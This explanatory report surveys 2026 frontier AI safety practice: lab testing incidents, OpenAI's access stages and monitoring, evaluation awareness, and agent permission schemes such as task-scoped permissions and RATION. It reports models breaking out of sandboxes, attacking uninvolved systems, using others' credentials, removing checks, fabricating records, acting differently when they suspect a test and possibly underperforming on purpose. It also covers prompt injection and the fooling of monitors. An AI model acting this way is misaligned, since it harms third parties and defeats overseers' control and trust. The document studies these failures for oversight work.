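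It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what this means in practice, but the company set no maximum probability of harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but objects that its sections on safeguards generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Without a required level of confidence, the company can always conclude that its safeguards are sufficient.

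Outside testers provided useful evidence on some parts of the decision. Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks, with more information than an ordinary user gets about which layer of the safeguards had stopped them. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research tested how the model behaves, which is separate from its hacking ability and from how well the filters stop a malicious user.

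The four companies found no serious jailbreak, which is encouraging, but OpenAI's own searches found new methods that got Astra to help with exploits. Its teams could read the model's reasoning and the internal rules for blocking requests. One part of their automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. OpenAI added protections against the methods it found. A determined attacker would have less information than these teams, but could keep trying for months after release.

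None of the outside testers could stop the launch. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to independent tests of a model's abilities only when it considers them warranted and they are "available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal report on the safeguards, and OpenAI included only a summary of that report in the system card. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish details that would help attackers, but it could still show the full report to a trusted reviewer. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report, but OpenAI does not report a comparable review for Astra.

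OpenAI said in its 1 September announcement that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its safeguards. This is some evidence that the company's internal checks can delay a model, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept when it released Astra.

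## Behaviour tests and internet access after the 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real computer systems during tests run by their developers or outside testers. Nobody had asked the models to attack those systems. The companies then restricted what models can access during training and testing, and OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved.

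### How test models reached real systems

Most of the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. Developers run these tests without the usual safeguards because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. The companies therefore relied on the test environment to contain the model. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented its July incident, and Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

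Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of their test environment and into a database at Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which draws on messages seen by The New York Times.

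Anthropic told its models in prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open from the start. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Meta disclosed a similar misconfiguration at an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reposted on US Representative Ted Lieu's website.

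In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The institute (2026) reported no real-world harm but called the incident serious. Better isolation would have prevented the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but because the institute meant the model to be online, only the model's own restraint or a monitor could have stopped this attack.

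### OpenAI's three stages of access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages and requires the model to pass a safety review before moving from one to the next.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Browsers, coding tools and other software in a sealed environment, without the live internet during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring |
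| Internal use | The wider internet, Slack, company code and internal systems, as employees allow | The model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended), limits in the surrounding software, and live monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever the product and the customer allow, which for Codex can include the customer's own computer | Alignment, limits in the surrounding software, monitoring, and safeguards against misuse |

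The list of what employees can open up comes from the Chinese technology site IT Home's summary of the post. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the protections together are enough for the model's access and capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee may examine these decisions, but OpenAI does not promise in the post that they will examine every one.

OpenAI reached its ban on live internet access in stages. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with possible internet access, then restored this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The largest planned run stayed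 on hold until 28 August.

Some connections remained for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking identities. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also had teams of its own agents attack the research environment, and they found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

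OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. Models still learn to browse, but they use a stored copy of web pages, which OpenAI calls an offline world. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still use it.

The ban limits what a model may reach, but the computers are still physically connected to the outside world. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* explains that OpenAI needs some external connections for monitoring and testing. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler points out in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* that full physical separation would require research teams to work at data centres around the world. OpenAI's claim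 about its defences is fairly narrow. It said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that its attacking agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

Monitoring therefore still matters. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor all training and testing that involved tools, but it now requires this for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the problem looks like a serious breach and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. IT Home reports that OpenAI can then cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. A model might therefore keep running for about an hour after the first warning sign. An hour is a long time for an attack, but the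 runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

OpenAI has not set a test for ending the ban. Engadget reports that the ban will last until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but does not say what those improvements would be. The company did include large-scale attacks by its own agents in the safety case for continuing frontier training, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the training is safe enough to go ahead.

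Anthropic also changed its access rules, though press accounts differ on how much. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic disabled live web access for internal evaluations, while The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* says only that the company began restricting internet access for its newest models. Anthropic also set requirements for outside testers who run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

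### GPT-6.1 Astra and the second condition

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for hacking. On 28 September, it announced a delay to the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

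Persistence makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous. A good coding agent tries another method when a program crashes, but it exceeds its authority if it does the same after a person or a security check has refused permission. A test that only counts completed tasks would reward both behaviours.

OpenAI had prepared for such a decision in August, when it began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI may now withhold a model because of how it tends to behave, even if the safeguards are adequate for its capabilities.

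This condition is less precise than the first. The definition of Critical is vague in places, but outsiders can compare it with the evidence. For this condition, OpenAI has not published how often a model may exceed its instructions and still be released. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, lists the kinds of failure its tests for GPT-6.2 models cover but gives no pass mark for any of them. These failures include bypassing an explicit refusal, hiding obstacles from the user, exposing sensitive data and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents.

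### Do models keep to their limits?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark its agents had been running when they broke out. It told the model to develop exploits and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether the model would attack them instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and still solved some tasks legitimately. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked one of the model's actions during ordinary office work. The model passed if it stopped or found a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or tried to get round the reviewer. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

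Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the models could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
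|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could be chance, since a measured rate of 3.1% across 1,800 scenarios has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. These figures also can't be used to rank Astra against Mythos 5.2, because the two companies built different traps into their tests.

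Anthropic also simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did similar things about 30% of the time. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos 5.2's misbehaviour as low. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed, though he disputed Anthropic's judgement on automated research.

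A good result for one version does not carry over to the next. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra as its best-aligned model to date, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the newer model's behaviour fell short.

### What a clean record is worth

OpenAI's announcement of Astra's result does not give the number of tests. That number matters because a model that fails rarely can easily pass a short series of tests.

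Suppose that a model breaks its limits with probability p on each task, and that the tasks are independent. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

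One hundred clean tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't establish that. For a product that carries out a million tasks, the bounds are as follows.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
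| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer who wanted to rule out a failure rate above one in a million tasks would need three million tests without a failure. This assumes the tests are independent, but a tester may learn little more from a hundred slight variations on one scenario than from the scenario itself.

The tests must also resemble the tasks that people give the model. Most users don't set tasks that only a sandbox escape can solve, so multiplying Mythos 5.2's 3.1% by a million would greatly exaggerate its failures in ordinary use. But users also create situations that no tester has thought of. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's.

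Anthropic's incidents were also rare. The first three involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A tester who drew 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing no incident.

Monitoring can reduce the damage. A monitor that stopped 99% of violations would cut a hypothetical 30,000 to 300. But this estimate does not hold if the monitor makes the same mistake as the model. Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts and found that those reading the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's insistent claims that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

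### When a model suspects a test

Running more tests reduces the error from a small sample. But if a model behaves differently when tested, the 3/n bound applies only to its behaviour in tests, however many are run.

Models often suspect that they are being tested. Researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real use of Codex. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

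All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect a model that suspects a test to behave better. Their behaviour seemed to depend on which test they thought they were taking. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious planted instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so the size of the gap between test and real behaviour is uncertain.

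A model that suspects it is being tested can also look safer than it is. *WARP*, a study of web-browsing agents, covered six leading models and four sets of prompt-injection tests. On one set, adding an explicit hint that the agent was in a test cut the measured attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points. A hint of the same length about something else had no such effect.

Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, so some of the drop from 39% to 3.1% may reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behaviour. Recognising a test could also make the results look worse, because a model may be more likely to break out if it identifies its surroundings as simulated. In Anthropic's simulated replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were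 simulated.

The claim that Mythos 5 thought it was in a simulation is a weak excuse for its attacks. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models and recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that the setting is simulated. That seems right, because a bad result still shows that the model will do harm when it can find a reason to discount the consequences. If a model suspects that it is being tested, a good result doesn't show what it would do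 unobserved.

Counting how often models write that they are being tested probably understates how often they recognise a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* investigates models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test but don't mention it, which monitors of their written output would miss. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

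### Tests built from real use

Developers have mainly responded by making tests more realistic. Anthropic now starts some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. If the task involves tools, a second model simulates their responses using a snapshot of the original files and a record of the session. This lets the new model act differently from the old one without touching a live system.

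The invented responses are the weak point, because a capable model may notice that the setting is artificial if one response contradicts an earlier one. OpenAI finds that each generation of models gets better at noticing this. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey of the evidence, describes two other approaches: limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and suppressing their awareness of being tested.

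OpenAI also watches models during real work, where there is no test for them to recognise. But monitors miss some failures, and safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next. Rare failures may also take a long time to appear. To find them sooner, OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power and lets them keep changing a task until a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost ones. This search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

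Imperfect tests can still be useful for comparing models. In OpenAI's study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, even though the test's absolute rates were wrong. The drop from 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol to none for Astra is therefore reasonable evidence that Astra keeps to its limits better than Sol does. But a company needs to know how often Astra will break those limits before granting it wider access, and the drop is poor evidence of that.

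Outsiders are beginning to check some of this evidence. METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents and has access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models during training and internal use. Apollo will assess, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can publish information based on what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms that information or Apollo can establish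 it independently.

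## Permissions for single tools and actions inside deployed agents

A bank or an oil company that deploys a released model as an agent must decide whether the agent may only read a database or also change it, and who must approve any change. Some organisations give each agent an overall level of autonomy, and others write rules for each kind of action. Researchers are also testing software that sets new permissions for an agent for each task.

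### Capability levels and allowed autonomy

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, rates AI agents. They compare an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs approval for it. Reviewers therefore give every agent two ratings, one for what it can do (C1 to C5) and one for what it is allowed to do (A1 to A5).

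| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Allowed autonomy: what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Carry out one bounded task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Carry out several steps under supervision. Each action needs approval, a way to reverse it, or some other protection against harm. |
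| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended job from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step, even if some steps are irreversible |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor itself and adapt | Make and carry out decisions within a policy that people set in advance |

The capability level limits the autonomy level, so a C3 system can receive A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at a given autonomy level is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level, and if even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application.

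The move from A2 to A3 matters most in practice because the agent starts to act instead of only advising. At A4, people no longer check individual steps, so safety depends on how well they wrote the goal and the limits beforehand. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

In Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, greater ability triggers safeguards. ExxonMobil can give a more capable agent more autonomy, and it bases restrictions on what could go wrong in the particular job. It can also raise or lower an agent's autonomy without retesting its abilities.

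### Two agents at ExxonMobil

One of the company's systems maintains data from drilling sensors. When an employee asks it to find and fix gaps, a supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents, which locate the gaps, read the logs to find the cause, and start a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent is only C3, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents can break a goal into steps and complete it.

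ExxonMobil runs this system at A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that depends on the repaired records, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste a lot of computing power. A person therefore approves the important actions and can reverse them. The company was willing to go as high as A3 because staff can check the results against the original data, each agent reasons in short chains of three or four steps, and repairs are reversible, although staff can only reverse the errors they notice.

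The other system helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 free-text reports a year. It searches databases and operating procedures, reads technical drawings and calculates equipment sizes. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3, but the company allows it only A2, so it gives advice and engineers make the decisions. Its conclusions often depend on engineers' unwritten knowledge and can't be checked against an independent record, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

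Both systems ended up one level below their ceiling, but Zheng and colleagues would allow an agent the full level if its risks were well understood and under control. The two decisions depended mainly on whether people could check the agent's work and undo its actions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a general account of delegation from Google DeepMind, gives both properties a similar role. It argues that hard-to-verify work requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight, and that sending an email to an outsider calls for tighter limits on authority than drafting one.

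Zheng and colleagues present the two cases as proof that the framework manages risk effectively. But they report no error rates or incidents, so the cases show how reviewers reasoned but not whether the agents became safer. The framework depends on ExxonMobil's internal questionnaires and risk advisers to determine whether a risk is acceptable, and the paper doesn't specify the threshold they use. The advisory system also relies on engineers to catch bad recommendations, which gets harder as they come to trust it.

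### From a level to a list of actions

Software can't determine from a label such as A3 which commands to block. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, treat the level as a summary and put the permissions in an "operating envelope", which lists what the agent may do and when it must hand a decision to a person. They have tried the method only on a fictional bank.

Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office work, made such a list for its own IT helpdesk. It scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the three resulting tiers. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer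 audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and updates to live systems.

Dayos counts everything in the lowest tier as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests. The company can withdraw access the agent gave to the wrong person, but it can't take back files the person has already copied.

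Coding agents have a similar list built in. IMDA reports these default settings for CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent.

| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for one session |
| Run commands | Approval, which lasts permanently for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the web | Approval |
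| Use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when a new server first connects |

Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for a prototype with no access to live systems, and stricter ones for a project that handles passwords or customer data.

Approval lasts longer for commands than for file edits, although a command can do much more damage. Users don't have to approve the same test command repeatedly, but one careless approval can apply for months. Tencent partly reduces this risk with a monitor that looks for suspicious commands and requires fresh approval for them, even if the user has already approved that kind of command.

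CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language before the user approves them. For a database backup, it describes where the copy will go and adds that the original will not change. This helps people who can't read the command. But if the same model writes both the command and the explanation, the explanation may be false when the model has misunderstood the task or an attacker has manipulated it.

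People who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who never objects may be approving proposals without reading them, or the proposals may all be good. An organisation would have to plant some bad proposals to find out which. IMDA also prefers software-enforced limits to written instructions for the model, and advises blocking an action by default when no approver is available.

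### Permissions for each task

The rules above stay the same whatever the agent is working on. Companies usually give employees permissions by role because issuing new ones for every task would take too long. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and grant only the permissions the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests whether this works well enough to use.

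The test used 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a list of the permissions it required, out of a possible 15. Four of the permissions, including reading databases, were high-risk, eight were medium-risk and three were low-risk. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, which received instructions and six examples.

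For every task, each model estimated how likely the task was to need each permission. The software granted a permission if the estimate passed a cutoff. Two of the six settings Noyan tried used one cutoff for all permissions, and the other four used higher cutoffs for riskier ones.

Before running the experiment, he set a standard for real use. Undershoot, the share of tasks that lose at least one permission they need, had to be under 10%. Precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90 across the 15 permissions.

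| Cutoffs for high / medium / low risk | RoBERTa undershoot | RoBERTa precision | Haiku undershoot | Haiku precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.941 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.5 for all | 22% | 0.898 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 21% | 0.915 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 21% | 0.897 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 18% | 0.885 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 16% | 0.832 | 10% | 0.697 |

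No setting met the standard with either model. RoBERTa was precise enough at two settings, but at both it withheld a necessary permission from more than a fifth of the tasks. Haiku's undershoot was very close to the limit at its loosest setting, where about three in ten of its grants were unnecessary. With only 100 test tasks, an undershoot of 21% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences between settings mean little.

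Noyan recommends 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 as the best balance. At this setting, combined with limits for each department, the RoBERTa system removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted permissions that an agent with all 15 would hold, compared with 27.9% for department limits alone. The improvement is large, but the measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needs, so software that refused everything would score 100%.

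Noyan argues that the permissions are now a bigger problem than the model. "Read the database" covers both a harmless lookup and a search through customer records, and no classifier can grant one without the other. Splitting such permissions should reduce unnecessary grants, a quarter of which involved database reading. It is less likely to fix the undershoot, the condition every setting failed, because wrong refusals were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. When Noyan replaced the model's decision on external email with a fixed rule, undershoot fell only from 21% to 18%.

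All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't test how the system performs under attack. The software reads the task before the agent starts work, so a web page the agent opens later can't cause the software to grant more permissions. But an attacker who can alter the task description can obtain extra permissions.

### The costs behind a cutoff

Noyan chose his cutoffs by trying them out, but an organisation can also work them out from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let H be the cost of granting a permission that the task doesn't need, B the cost of refusing one that it does need, and p the probability that the task needs it. Granting has an expected cost of (1 − p)H, and refusing has an expected cost of pB. Granting is therefore better when

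(1 − p)H < pB.

Adding pH to both sides gives H < p(H + B), so the software should grant the permission when

p > H/(H + B).

Noyan recommends cutoffs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, from the highest-risk tier to the lowest. A cutoff of 0.8 is right if a wrong grant is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. By the same formula, the cutoff is 0.6 if a wrong grant is 1.5 times as bad, and 0.4 if it is two thirds as bad. If a wrong refusal is equally bad in every tier, Noyan's cutoffs imply that an unnecessary high-risk grant is six times as bad as a low-risk one. Yet when he measures the remaining risk, he counts it as only three times as bad. Keeping the low-risk cutoff at 0.4 and using his weights of 3, 2 and 1 would give cutoffs of about 0.67, 0.57 and 0.4.

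There is no agreed scale for these weights. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* uses penalties of 0, 1 and 4 for low-, medium- and high-risk tools, so that one irreversible action counts for more than two reversible ones. When its two annotators disagreed about a tool, they chose the higher risk level, reasoning that an extra request for authorisation does less harm than an exposed tool.

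H is hard to estimate because most unnecessary permissions do no harm. Suppose an attacker or a confused agent misuses one in 1,000 of them, at a cost of $16,000 each time. H is then $16. If a wrong refusal costs an employee $4 worth of time, the cutoff is 16/20 = 0.8. If the refusal instead ruins an overnight job worth $64, the cutoff for the same permission falls to 0.2. If misuse would cost $1.6 million, H rises to $1,600, and with the $4 refusal the software would have to be 99.75% sure that the permission is needed. A model trained on 500 examples can't provide that certainty, so the organisation would do better to ask a person every time.

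The rule also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that granting a necessary permission carries no risk, though an agent that needs to send email can still send the wrong message.

### Limits that accumulate over a task

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination, like the coding assistant's access to both passwords and the internet. Noyan tested rules that remove one permission from such a pair, for instance database reading and web requests, before the task begins. When the rules used department limits alone, without the model's estimates, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks, including 31% of those in the data and analytics department. Only one of the 57 would have used both permissions. He suggests blocking one permission only after the agent has used the other, but he has not tested this.

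A permitted action can also be dangerous when repeated. A limit of $200 per transfer does not stop an agent from spending $2,000 in ten transfers, but a total limit of $500 would block the third $200 transfer. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to restart a service. An attacker who gets the agent to restart it repeatedly can keep the service offline, even though each restart is allowed.

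RATION, built by researchers at the AI company Perplexity and two American universities, combines limits on each call with limits on the whole task. Before the agent starts, a language model takes explicit limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend. It also matches the request to similar past tasks, which show which tools are usually used and how many tool calls, data changes and tokens (units of text) are typical. Ordinary software without a language model then checks every call.

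The software blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. The limits based on past tasks are softer. RATION sets them at a level that 95% of past runs stayed below, so some normal tasks will exceed them. When that happens, the software holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the limit by half, so an agent that insists can continue for some time.

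Du and colleagues added the limits one at a time and tested them against prompt injection. The results below are from AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, and from the telecoms part of a larger benchmark called DTap.

| Limits in force | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, telecoms | Tasks completed under attack, telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
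| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 42.3% | 80.6% |
| The user's limits on each call | 22.4% | 59.4% | 17.2% | 79.3% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 9.1% | 63.0% | 14.7% | 78.5% |
| Also the list of usual tools | 5.9% | 63.6% | 6.4% | 77.0% |
| Also the usual totals from past tasks | 1.4% | 57.3% | 6.4% | 79.2% |

Limits on single calls accounted for most of the benefit on both benchmarks. Adding limits on totals made little difference in telecoms, but on AgentDyn the user's own totals cut successful attacks from 22.4% to 9.1%. The totals from past tasks stopped most of the remaining attacks on AgentDyn, but the share of tasks completed fell by about 6 points. Each completion figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so some of the fall may be due to chance.

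Du and colleagues tested their defence, RATION, on four benchmarks. Across all of DTap, the hardest of them, 16.5% of attacks still succeeded, down from 38.7%, and the agent completed no fewer tasks. A simpler defence that hides most tools from the agent reduced successful attacks to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack, compared with 69.1% with RATION. Strict permissions usually prevent agents from completing some of their tasks, and RATION handled this problem better than the 13 alternatives in the comparison.

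Attackers who know about the limits succeed more often. In telecoms, attacks designed to beat RATION succeeded up to 15.7% of the time, mostly by tampering with the descriptions that tell the agent what its tools do. Restoring the original descriptions before each task cut the success rate to 1.2%.

The limits also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, where the user named a web address that did not exist, RATION cut unsafe responses from 83.3% of runs without any defence to zero. The unsafe responses included trying other addresses that nobody had asked for.

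### Government guidance on agent permissions

Singapore's government launched its framework for agents in January 2026 and published a revised version in May. Besides advising on approvals, IMDA recommends giving agents only the tools and data they need, and preventing employees from granting agents more access than they have themselves. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it. The framework sets no numerical cutoffs and lets each organisation decide how much remaining risk it can tolerate. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

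The United States is still working on standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, as National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports. NIST asked for comments on agent security and on how to establish an agent's identity and authority. One proposed project would adapt the systems companies already use to manage employees' access. The law firm Pillsbury notes that none of this is binding, although NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers demand in contracts.

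China has gone further towards regulation. On 8 May 2026, its internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a policy document on agents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the document calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. Users must keep the final say, and agents must not exceed what users have authorised. The document doesn't specify which actions belong in which group, so it is unclear whether an agent may, for example, make a small payment by itself.

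In sensitive sectors, Chinese regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to require filings, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and ordinary office work, oversight will rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules. The document also supports mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security.

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "implementation guidelines", and the document's provisions on permissions are mostly instructions to develop rules. Companies' binding duties will come from existing laws and from later sector rules and mandatory standards. Of the three governments, China's has the clearest plan to make limits on agents compulsory, but it has not yet turned the three kinds of decision into a list that companies could program into their software.

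## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

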